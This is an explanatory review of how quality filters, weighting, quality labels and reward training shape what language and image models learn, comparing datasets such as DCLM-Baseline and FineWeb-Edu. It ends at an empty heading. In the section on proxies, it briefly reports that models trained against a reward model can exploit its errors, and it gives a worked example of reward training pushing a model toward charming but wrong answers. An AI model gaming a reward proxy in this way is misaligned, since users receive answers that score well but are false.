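# How data quality labels and filtering shape what generative models learn

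## How training data and quality signals reach a model

Generative models are programs that produce text, computer code or images after training on large collections of examples, most of them gathered from the web. Developers usually score these examples for quality, either with an automatic measure or by how people reacted to them, and then use the scores to decide which examples the model trains on, how often, and with what description. A quality signal is any score or mark that ranks training examples in this way, such as a classifier's output, a vote count, or the name of the website a page came from. Its effect depends on what the model learns from its data and on when in training the signal is introduced.

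### Learning what is frequent

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on image generation, defines a deep generative model as a neural network that learns a probability distribution over data such as text, images or audio, so that it can produce new examples resembling the old ones. For text, the distribution covers sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model builds the probability of a whole passage out of smaller probabilities, one for each token given everything before it:

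$$P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable parameters, often many billions of them. Training changes $\theta$ to make the training text as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log P_\theta(x)$ over the passages $x$ in the corpus. To generate text, the model draws a token from its distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats.

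This procedure teaches a model to repeat a popular mistake about as often as the mistake appears in its data. Suppose that 1,000 passages in a corpus state whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and that 700 of them wrongly state that it is. If the model gives the wrong answer with probability $q$, its average loss on these passages is $-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$, which is smallest when $q = 0.7$. The loss depends on how often each answer appears, not on whether it is true. A sampler that always took the most likely word would give the wrong answer every time. As Aboulalaâ (2026) writes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct." *Language Models* (2023), a guide for newcomers, gives a more serious example: the claim that vaccines cause autism, which people have repeated so widely that a model may absorb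 it as a pattern.

The model's probabilities depend on context, so the 70% is an average over contexts. After a page written like an astronomy textbook, the wrong answer may be rare. Much of what quality labels can achieve relies on this dependence. Even so, training forces the model to leave some probability on everything in the corpus, including statements that hardly anyone made, because the loss grows without limit as the model's probability for a training passage approaches zero.

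Image generators reach the same result in a different way. For a diffusion model, the common type, developers add random noise to each training picture in many small steps, perhaps a thousand, until nothing recognisable remains. They train a network to reverse these steps. The trained network can then turn fresh noise into a new picture, guided by a caption at every step. If most training pictures captioned "Viking" show horned helmets, most of the generated Vikings will wear them too, even though archaeological evidence does not support this detail.

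Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model fitted well to error-free text will still generate some errors. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the model should invent answers at a rate at least about equal to the share of facts that occur only once in training. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They treat the copying of errors already in the corpus as a separate cause. A quality signal can reduce copied errors but has much less effect on invented ones, and a strict filter could conceivably increase invention by removing a fact's second and third mentions.

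### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text or to reconstruct images. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete run at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens for practice with long documents. For the larger of the two models, these three steps took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and the remaining stages took about nine days.

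Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want, typically requests paired with good answers. The model still learns by imitation, but from a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. Next, developers train it on human preferences. In the usual method, described in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), people compare alternative answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make answers that the reward model scores highly more probable. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, developers can reward correct results directly.

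Developers train image generators in much the same order. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes pretraining on noisy web data, then fine-tuning on curated images, then optimisation for human preference. Selection also becomes stricter as training proceeds. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on an image model from the Qwen series, describes low-resolution training with filters that remove images with abnormal information content or poorly matching captions. Other filters select for resolution, fidelity and visual appeal, and training ends with fine-tuning on refined data. Only the caption filter checks what an image shows, and it does so against a caption that may itself be wrong.

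Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so pretraining data has to be scored by a fast, inexpensive method, while the last stages of training use less data and can draw on human judgement. In *What is data quality?*, Xie (2024) observes that developers want pretraining data to be broad because they do not yet know all the ways the model will be used, whereas the later stages draw out particular behaviour. A mistaken score in pretraining therefore affects what the model knows, while one near the end mostly affects which parts of that knowledge it shows. Kalai and colleagues note, however, that the later stages reduce certain errors copied from the corpus, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

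### Four uses of a score

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a utility function, which gives each item a number, from a selection mechanism, which turns that number into a decision. Discussions of "filtering" tend to merge the two. The number is the quality signal of item $x$, written $s(x)$. It can be used in four ways, only two of which select training items.

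The simplest is to drop items. A quality filter keeps whatever scores above a threshold $t$ and discards the rest. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write this as a change to the quantity that training maximises, with $\pi_\theta(x)$ for the probability the model gives to $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{drop}}(x)=\begin{cases}\log \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } s(x)>t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

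The pipeline in *Lens* (2026), a report on an image generator, discards every picture that an automatic predictor of aesthetic appeal scores below 3.

Weighting replaces the cliff edge with a slope. Every item stays in principle, and better ones count for more:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weight}}(x)=w(s(x))\,\log \pi_\theta(x),\qquad \text{for example } w(s)=\exp(s/\beta)$$

A small $\beta$ makes the weights differ sharply, and a large one makes them nearly equal. Developers often weight documents by repeating them. Ettinger and colleagues plot the number of copies against quality rank. In their illustration, the bottom 40% of documents are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times, which combines filtering with weighting. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, instead sample documents with probability proportional to $\exp(s/\tau)$. With $\tau=2$, a document that scores one point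 above another is about 1.6 times as likely to be picked on a given draw; with $\tau=0.5$, it is more than seven times as likely. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the method keeps only the top-scoring documents, and as $\tau$ grows, it approaches uniform random sampling.

A developer can also leave the item in and write the score into it. Such a visible label might be a marker for "good" or "bad" at the head of a document, or a few words in an image caption. Training then covers the label $c$ and the content together:

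$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(x)=\log \pi_\theta(c,x)=\log \pi_\theta(c)+\log \pi_\theta(x\mid c)$$

A model trained on data with quality labels learns what both good and bad items look like. When using the model, the developer supplies the good label and samples from $\pi_\theta(x\mid c=\text{good})$. For instance, a developer can train a programming model on scripts marked tidy or untidy, then give it the tidy marker before it writes new code.

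Rewarding is different in kind, because the score now applies to what the model produces. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the standard version, which maximises the expected reward $r(x)$ minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$$

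$Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model gives a correct but dull answer 60% of the time and a wrong but charming one 40% of the time, and the charming answer's reward is one point higher. At $\beta=0.5$, the charming answer's odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, so the model gives the wrong answer 83% of the time. Korbak and his co-authors show that without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward measures human preference perfectly.

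### What a discarded document fails to teach

In theory, the four uses are closely related. Dropping, weighting and rewarding each multiply a distribution by some function of the score and rescale the result. Wettig and colleagues show that sampling by $\exp(s/\tau)$ approximates ordinary pretraining followed by reward training, with $\tau$ in place of $\beta$. Labelling is also similar to filtering, because a model that had learned its labelled corpus perfectly would, given the good label, sample from the documents with $s(x)>t$ in their natural proportions, and a filter with threshold $t$ keeps the same documents.

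Real networks learn imperfectly and use the same parameters for good and bad text, so it matters whether a quality signal reaches them through filtering or labelling. For example, a badly spelt forum thread about a rare illness might describe the symptoms precisely but recommend a useless remedy. If a filter removes the thread because of its spelling, the model learns neither the symptoms nor the remedy from it. If the thread is labelled "bad" instead, the model still learns to predict every word, and some of what it learns about the illness may also be useful under the "good" label. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2023 for keeping undesirable text in pretraining on these grounds, since the model can learn from it without imitating it later. However, the model also learns the remedy, and the label protects users only to the extent that the model has associated that claim with the label.

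Reward training cannot restore what was lost. Its formula multiplies each answer's probability under the original model, $\pi_0$, by a factor that depends on the reward. An answer that $\pi_0$ would never give therefore keeps a probability of zero whatever the reward, and one that it would almost never give needs a very large reward to appear.

### Three things called quality

Nothing so far specifies what $s(x)$ measures. In the literature on training data, "quality" can mean any of at least three properties, and a document can have any one without the others.

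For many developers, data quality means usefulness for benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models. Xie defends a careful version of this view, in which data are good to the extent that a model trained on them does well on the tasks that matter, for a given model and training budget. Strictly, this is a property of the process that generates a dataset, not of single documents. If the web held a million copies of its best page, picking the million top-scoring pages would produce a dataset of that one page repeated. Quality can also mean appeal, which is how readily people like, share or choose something. It can also mean truth or correctness, which is agreement with the facts or, for code, with the specification the program is supposed to meet.

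A parent's vivid, fragmented post blaming a vaccine for their child's autism could be shared two hundred thousand times, even though its central claim is false. A developer who ranked pages by shares would put it near the top, but it would do little for a model's benchmark score because it has no explanations or worked reasoning and few general facts. If someone rewrote it as a calm article with definitions and numbered steps, it would probably rank higher for educational value without being any truer. Ratings that mention facts don't reliably filter out false claims either. One of the four ratings that Wettig and colleagues built is based on which of two texts contains more "facts and trivia", and they found that this wording helped to pick out facts about fictional worlds.

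Every quality signal is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one a developer wants. One proxy often depends on another. A classifier may score a page by how closely it resembles a reference set, a small collection of examples that the classifier's developers treat as good. They may have chosen that set because it raised benchmark scores, and benchmarks, as Xie points out, are themselves substitutes for real people using the model. Wettig and colleagues call Wikipedia, a common reference set, an "imprecise proxy" for quality. None of these steps has to measure whether a text is true, though they may still favour true text because careful writing and careful checking often go together.

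The harm from a weak correlation between a proxy and its target depends on how the proxy is used. A proxy may track its target well over a whole corpus but poorly among the highest-scoring documents, where a strict filter or a steep weighting concentrates the training. With a filter, the proxy's errors are limited to existing documents. Reward training generates new outputs and reinforces those that score well, so it can uncover errors that no existing document would have exposed. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their 2022 paper that a reward model "is always a proxy", and they warned that language models trained against one can exploit its errors.

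## Filters that score documents for quality

Much of the text in a language model's pretraining data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that mixes articles with menus, adverts, error messages and spam. Developers usually clean it first with hand-written rules, which take little compute to run, and then rank the remaining pages with a model. That model may score a page by how predictable its text is, how closely it resembles a chosen set of examples, or what grade a larger language model would give it.

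### Rules and predictability

Rules check properties that a short program can count. Wettig and colleagues describe typical rules that set limits on average word length, the share of very common words such as "the" and "of", and the amount of repetition. A page of product codes fails on word length, and a bare list of keywords fails because it has too few common words. Each page either passes or fails, so rules can remove rubbish but can't pick out the best remaining pages.

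Basic cleaning still matters a good deal. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran 416 experiments that varied the data while keeping the model design and training procedure fixed at each scale. Their main score, CORE, averages 22 benchmarks and runs from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect answers. They first trained models with about 7 billion parameters on four existing corpora, all cleaned with various rules, and got scores between 34.2 and 36.9. The best corpus, RefinedWeb, contained only web pages, while two of the others also included sources such as Wikipedia. With smaller models, replacing a program that leaves menus and sidebars in the text it extracts from web pages raised the score from 20.7 to 24.5.

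Perplexity is a measure of how hard a text is to predict. A developer takes a language model that already exists, the reference model, and computes

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

for a document of $T$ tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the reference model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The usual filter keeps documents with low perplexity, because garbled text is hard to predict. Unfortunately, as Wettig and colleagues point out, simple and repetitive text is easy to predict too. A page that repeats "buy now" two hundred times would do very well.

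Experiments with perplexity filters have had mixed results. Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, selected in various ways from a larger corpus, and averaged their scores on ten benchmarks. Models trained on randomly selected documents scored 44.9, compared with 43.5 for the highest-perplexity documents and 41.7 for the lowest. Li and colleagues, however, found that a perplexity filter raised CORE from 27.5 to 29.0.

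The choice of reference model may explain the difference. Li and colleagues used a small model trained only on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, so low perplexity partly meant that a page resembled edited writing. Wettig and colleagues used a general-purpose model, and their corpus was already fairly clean. *DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that perplexity filtering does worse than random selection, but its benchmark scores for these baselines match the earlier ones to the decimal, so they probably come from the same models and are not an independent replication.

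### Classifiers and the likelihood ratio

Classifier-based quality filtering scores a document by how strongly its features indicate that it belongs to a reference set such as Wikipedia. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure and analyse what it selects. The developer takes equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the ordinary web, converts each into a list of numbers that summarises its content, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The developer then scores every web page with the classifier and keeps the highest-scoring pages, for example the top 10%.

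Suppose the classifier is as good as it could possibly be. Its score for a document $x$ is then

$$s=\frac{p_{\text{HQ}}}{p_{\text{HQ}}+p_{\text{LQ}}}$$

where $p_{\text{HQ}}$ is the probability of drawing $x$ from the reference set ("high quality") and $p_{\text{LQ}}$ is the probability of drawing it from the ordinary web ("low quality"). The score always rises with the likelihood ratio $r=p_{\text{HQ}}/p_{\text{LQ}}$, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by this ratio.

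The ranking can be surprising. Take two documents with these probabilities, which are far larger than real ones but give the same kind of result:

| Document | $p_{\text{HQ}}$ | $p_{\text{LQ}}$ | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

A ranks higher than B even though B is twice as likely under the reference set. If the reference set consists of questions and answers, B might be a chatty reply about which phone to buy. Such replies are common in the reference set but even more common elsewhere on the web. A might be a worked explanation of compound interest, which is rarer in both places but relatively concentrated in the reference set. The filter therefore favors documents that resemble the examples and also differ from ordinary web text.

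It also doesn't reproduce the reference set's proportions. Above the threshold $\tau$, documents stay in the proportions in which they occur on the web. Nait Saada and colleagues write the distribution of the filtered text as

$$p_{\text{kept}}=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbf{1}[r\ge\tau]\,p_{\text{LQ}}=w\,p_{\text{HQ}},\qquad w\propto\frac{\mathbf{1}[r\ge\tau]}{r}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise, and $Z$ again rescales the total to one. The filter removes all documents below the threshold, including those that came from the reference set's most typical material. Documents that barely pass are over-represented relative to the reference set.

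Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with several reference sets and at several levels of strictness. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter, except with a mathematical reference set, for which very strict filtering was too specialised. The models' ability to predict their own reference set usually improved at first and then got worse, though it should have kept improving if the filter worked by finding similar text. With strict filters built on two of the sets, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the models predicted their own reference set less well than a model trained on unfiltered web text did.

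Stricter filtering can raise a model's benchmark scores while worsening its fit to the reference set, apparently because the classifier also scores some reference documents higher than others. Nait Saada and colleagues divided the reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one, which looks most like the ordinary web. The top groups were also closer to the benchmark questions. Fine-tuning a larger model on only the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, whereas the same amount of text from the whole set didn't help.

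A comparison with importance sampling, another selection method, supports this. Importance sampling aims to choose web documents whose overall mix matches the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, its models predicted OpenOrca better than the classifier's models did, but scored lower on ARC-Easy. With ARC-Easy's own questions as the reference set, its models both predicted the reference set better and scored higher on ARC-Easy, because the only aim was then to match the reference set.

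Nait Saada and colleagues also report that filtered web text can be better training material than the reference set, even when the reference set is large enough to train on without repeating text. Their model trained on filtered text reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for the one trained on the reference set. No hand-picked collection was large enough for this test, so they used the top 20% of web text, as scored by an OpenOrca classifier, as the reference set. They then trained a second classifier to recognise that text and kept the top 1%. The experiment therefore shows only that a strict second round of filtering can improve on a mild first round.

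Li and colleagues provide better evidence on hand-picked sources. They replaced a third of a web corpus with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, programming code and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. This raised CORE by 1.4 to 2.2 points for three lightly filtered corpora, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for web text that had passed their best classifier. Part of the loss may be because CORE mostly measures language understanding, so the benefits of material such as code add little to the score.

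Classifiers can also learn accidental features of the reference set. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and a classifier trained on them gave higher scores to short pages. The effect remained when Nait Saada and colleagues changed the range of lengths in the OpenOrca sample, and disappeared only when they also matched the lengths of the ordinary web examples.

They propose a separate test of whether a score measures quality. Because clean text is easier to learn from, a model trained on it should predict even dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text itself. This mostly held when they made dirty text by shuffling the words of some documents, but not when a classifier ranked the text. In one comparison, text with middling scores was better training material, by this test, than either the bottom 30% or the top 5%. They conclude that the scores are closer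 to measuring similarity in style or subject, and that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text.

### Which reference set to use

*DataComp-LM* remains the most useful public comparison of filters, although it dates from 2024 and its models are small by current standards. Li and colleagues started from web text that had already passed RefinedWeb's rules, applied different filters, and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each resulting dataset.

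| Filter added to the rules | What it does | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps all the text that passed the rules | 27.5 |
| SemDedup | Removes documents with similar content | 27.1 |
| Classifier on embeddings | Compares numerical summaries of documents with a reference set | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | Asks a language model whether a document is helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Keeps text that a reference model predicts well | 29.0 |
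| Top-k average logits | Keeps text for which a reference model is confident | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | Compares words and word pairs with a reference set | 30.2 |

The highest-scoring filter, fastText, is among the simplest. It was trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half ordinary web pages, and it could not follow an argument. Small gaps in the table mean little, because Li and colleagues could not repeat runs enough to measure chance variation. But the other classifier, which used much richer summaries of each document, scored three points lower, so sophistication doesn't explain the difference.

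The choice of reference set had a larger effect. The tests used models of about 7 billion parameters and kept the top 10% of documents each time. Using Wikipedia as the reference set led to a CORE score of 35.7. A mixture of Wikipedia, books and web pages recommended on Reddit, modelled on the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, reached 37.5. The best score, 41.0, came from combining OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers, with highly upvoted posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Votes therefore helped define quality in the best filter, but the score doesn't separate their effect from that of OpenHermes 2.5.

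Chatbot instructions and forum answers are not obviously "better" than an encyclopedia, but their form is closer to that of benchmarks, which mostly consist of questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) notes that Li and colleagues found this reference set by testing candidates against benchmarks. Its own method selects for benchmarks directly, ranking web documents by their similarity to benchmark training questions and training a classifier to predict the ranking. With less than half the computing power, models trained on the resulting text matched those trained on Li and colleagues' filtered dataset. They performed best on the benchmarks that the filter had targeted, but their broader abilities suffered somewhat.

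Such filters might let test questions into the training data. Li and colleagues looked for pages containing questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and removed the matching passages. The model's score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%, so the gains seem to come from material similar to the test rather than copies of it.

Li and colleagues also compared the filters with human judgment. Sixteen AI researchers and students labelled 499 random documents as good or bad for training a language model, with three people judging each document. They agreed with one another 71% of the time on average. Li and colleagues then measured how well each filter matched these labels, using the chance that it would rank a good document above a bad one. That chance was about 82% for AskLLM, yet models trained on the data it selected scored only about 28.5 on CORE. The chance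 was about 73% for both the best and the worst fastText filters, and several fastText filters led to CORE scores above 31.

Human judgement didn't predict which filter would produce the better model. Li and colleagues suggest that people may choose too narrow a range of documents. The sample was small, and judging documents one at a time cannot show what a whole dataset lacks. The instructions asked people to consider the benchmark tasks, everyday requests such as writing a letter or cooking a dish, and harmful content, so the labels weren't judgements of truth. One example they were given of a "good" document was a padded article about whether to buy a travel guide. The article claims that most travel books are in black and white.

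### Language models as raters

AskLLM's modest result applies to one question, whether a document is helpful, and other questions can give very different rankings. Wettig and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 which of two texts had the more polished and beautiful style, which contained more facts and trivia, which had more educational value, and which required more expertise to understand. They used pairs because the model was better at comparing texts than at scoring them individually. On ten documents that the researchers had ranked for style, the model's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the researchers' ranking, compared with 0.61 for its scores out of ten.

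Comparing every pair of documents in a web corpus would be impossible, so a smaller model has to learn the ratings. Wettig and colleagues collected judgements on 250,000 pairs for each question. They then trained the smaller model to give each text a rating $s$ such that

$$P(B\text{ beats }A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_B-s_A)}}$$

Under this formula, a text rated one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them. Even the smaller model needed the equivalent of 520 hours on a high-end processor to rate 260 billion tokens.

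Wettig and colleagues used these ratings to choose training data, favouring high-scoring documents without taking only the top ones. Selecting for educational value worked best, raising the average benchmark score from 44.9 to 46.7 and improving all ten results. A model trained on 50% more randomly chosen text scored 46.8, so the filter achieved about the same score with roughly a third less training data. Selecting for facts and trivia gave 46.2, and selecting for required expertise gave 46.0. Selecting for beautiful writing gave 45.0, almost no improvement, although it did help the model predict ordinary text.

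Wettig and colleagues found that the rating for educational value also mistakenly gives high scores to some documents that are about schools and universities but don't teach anything. A university's admissions page, for example, might score well. They suggest that a stronger model or a better prompt might fix the problem. Anyone who uses the rating without reading samples could easily miss it.

FineWeb-Edu, a widely used public dataset, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. A language model graded a sample of pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and a classifier that needs less compute learned to predict the grades. The standard version keeps pages that score at least 3, which leaves 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and it scored 41.9 on CORE and 37.3% on MMLU. The same amount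 of text from DCLM-Baseline, the dataset they built with their fastText filter, gave 48.9 and 50.8%. The gap suggests that educational pages aren't necessarily the most useful text for these tests, but the two datasets also differ in how their makers extracted and deduplicated the text, so the filters may not explain all of it.

To find a more systematic list of criteria, Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4 texts with extremely high or low perplexity and asked it to explain what made them unusual. They used its answers to derive 13 criteria, including coherence, originality, accuracy and consistency of style, and added an overall score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 rated 35,700 documents at a cost of $13,858, and the researchers trained a smaller model on those ratings to score the rest.

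Models trained on documents with an overall score of 1 averaged 38.4 on the ten benchmarks, and the average rose with each step of the scale to 49.1 for documents with a score of 5. Selecting documents by any of the 13 individual criteria also beat random selection, though selecting for accuracy gave a lower average (47.7) than selecting for consistency of style (48.7). Since every criterion helped, the ratings may largely reflect the same broad difference between careful writing and junk. The sampling method also balanced subjects and sources, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the ratings alone.

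### Open datasets in 2026

Developers still use the filters from 2024. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a training run for outside inspection, describes a mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. The web text comes from DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu pages that score at least 3. The developers kept the original quality scores and added only a few simple filters, so they adopted two earlier definitions of quality. DCLM-Baseline's is based on instructions and forum answers, and FineWeb-Edu's is based on a language model's ratings of educational value.

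Developers working in other languages have adapted the same methods. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) presents GigaVerbo-v2, a Portuguese corpus of 320 billion tokens in which every document has scores for educational quality and toxicity, so other developers can set their own thresholds. Documents with high toxicity scores are in a separate part of the corpus for research. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a collection of 41 billion tokens of European Portuguese. Its developers tested a quality classifier that runs before the rule-based filters, so that pages with high scores can skip them. This could save a good article that a crude rule would remove, for example because it contains a long list.

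A common objection to these filters is that they narrow the range of text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Li and colleagues' fastText filter with a method that chooses documents to be as different from one another as possible. Both kept 40% of a set of web pages. The fastText filter led to a higher average score on seven language benchmarks (50.2%) than the diverse selection (48.9%) or random selection (47.7%).

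The order changed when they measured how well the models predicted programming code. Models trained on the diverse selection needed 2.56 bits per byte, where lower is better, and those trained on the fastText-filtered text needed 2.67. The difference remained after they added a large amount of separate code to the training data. Models trained on the filtered text still did better on code than those trained on randomly chosen text, which needed 2.73 bits, so it seems too strong to call this a collapse in the coverage of code, as Ma and colleagues do. The experiment does show that a filter can be the best choice for one kind of task and clearly not the best for another. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), unfiltered text goes from the worst dataset to the best as computing power increases, so even the benefit on general text may depend on a limited training budget.

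### Whether the scores track truth

A classifier such as fastText scores a document based on its words and pairs of neighbouring words. Suppose a 1,000-word article about a medical trial ends by reporting that the drug reduced deaths, and someone changes "reduced" to "increased". The edit changes one of the article's 1,000 words and two of its 999 neighbouring pairs. The two versions will get almost the same score, though one is dangerously wrong. Such a classifier can score true documents higher than false ones only if the two tend to use different language.

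In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. They trained a classifier using Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes as good examples, and text from Common Crawl for comparison. The classifier could tell the two groups apart with about 92% accuracy. They then used it to score 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good reputation for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one.

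The scores for the two groups had almost the same distribution, and a statistical test found no significant difference ($p = 0.085$). With so many articles, the test would normally detect a gap of a little over two percentage points in the share of articles below any given score. If the filter favoured reliable outlets at all, the effect was very small. Because the ratings applied to whole outlets, some articles from unreliable sources were presumably accurate, which would weaken a real difference but is unlikely to hide a strong one. A more plausible explanation is that unreliable news sites publish articles in much the same style as reliable ones.

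The filter's scores also agreed poorly with other judgments of writing quality. Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and found a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which tended to include personal experiences, scored lower than essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels, and even lower than a collection of self-published fiction.

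They also used the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, after adjusting for other features. First- and second-person pronouns lowered the score by about 5 points, while doubling an article's length raised it by 9. The OpenOrca classifier instead gives higher scores to short documents, though length has little to do with quality.

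Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. Each effect was small. Scores were about one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, and all the social factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. But the effects point in the same direction, so they can add up to a substantial difference between a rich city and a poor rural area. Such a filter may remove accurate local knowledge because of how it is written. Gururangan and colleagues did not train language models on the filtered text, so they couldn't measure how this loss affects a model's answers.

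Raters based on language models show similar patterns. Wettig and colleagues applied their ratings to web pages on which people describe themselves, and kept 10% of the pages. Neutral ratings would have kept about 10% of each group's pages. Selecting for required expertise kept 21% of the pages by research associates, but 6% of those by people who called themselves quilters or "mommy". This difference is partly expected, since research does require expertise. But the expertise rating would still be a poor guide to accuracy on many subjects, including quilting.

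Gururangan and colleagues tested a filter designed in 2020, and the reference sets have changed since then. Newer work still examines whether classifiers confuse style with substance. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) uses automatic rewriting to change the format of web documents. This tests the question more directly than comparing different authors, because the content should stay roughly the same while the presentation changes. The rewriting is imperfect, so the paper's figures measure the problem only approximately.

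Some evidence suggests that quality filters help models get facts right. In Wettig and colleagues' experiment, selecting documents for educational value raised the average score on two tests of world knowledge from 14.9 to 15.7. Peng and colleagues reached 17.4 with the documents that received their highest overall score. *DataComp-LM* also reports large gains on MMLU, which has many factual questions. A filter that removes spam in favour of explanations gives a model more chances to learn established facts, even if nobody has checked the explanations. But these tests mostly cover textbook knowledge, on which careful and careless writers often agree. They are a much weaker measure of whether filtering helps models avoid popular misconceptions, which a fluent, well-organised page may repeat.

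## How strict a filter should be

A quality signal only ranks documents, so the developer still has to choose where to cut the ranking. A higher threshold raises the average quality of the documents, at least by the filter's standard, but leaves less text and less variety. The best threshold depends on how much computing power the developer has, because a long training run on a small dataset has to repeat the same text.

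### What repetition costs

Take a pool of $P$ tokens and a filter that keeps a fraction $f$ of them. If the model trains on $T$ tokens in total, it sees each remaining document about

$$r=\frac{T}{fP}$$

times. DCLM-Baseline, the fastText-filtered dataset from *DataComp-LM*, holds about 3.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion. In a run of 38 trillion tokens, a model would go through it ten times. A filter that kept ten times as much would supply fresh text throughout the run, though of lower average quality.

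Repeated text loses its value gradually. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, express the worth of $r$ passes over $D$ unique tokens as an equivalent amount of new text:

$$D_{\text{eff}}=D\left[1+r_1\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

The constant $r_1$ comes from fitting the formula to training runs. If it is 15, four passes are worth about 3.7 times the original dataset, ten passes are worth about 7.8 times, and more passes can never be worth more than 16 times. The formula follows work by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found in 2023 that four passes helped almost as much as the same amount of new text, and that repetition stopped helping after about 40 passes.

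*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) reports that aggressive filtering of Common Crawl made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao tentatively suggests that a strict filter relies too heavily on a proxy for quality. That problem would remain even if good text were unlimited.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed that the right threshold depends on how long the model trains. They trained models to match images with captions, starting from a pool of 128 million pairs. One filter kept the 10% of pairs whose captions best fitted their images. After 128 million training samples, models trained on the filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher than models trained on the unfiltered data, averaged over 18 tasks. After about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered pair more than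 30 times, the unfiltered data gave better results. With a similar filter, keeping the top 10 to 20% of pairs worked best for the shortest runs, and keeping 40%, the loosest setting tested, worked best for the longest.

### Training without a filter

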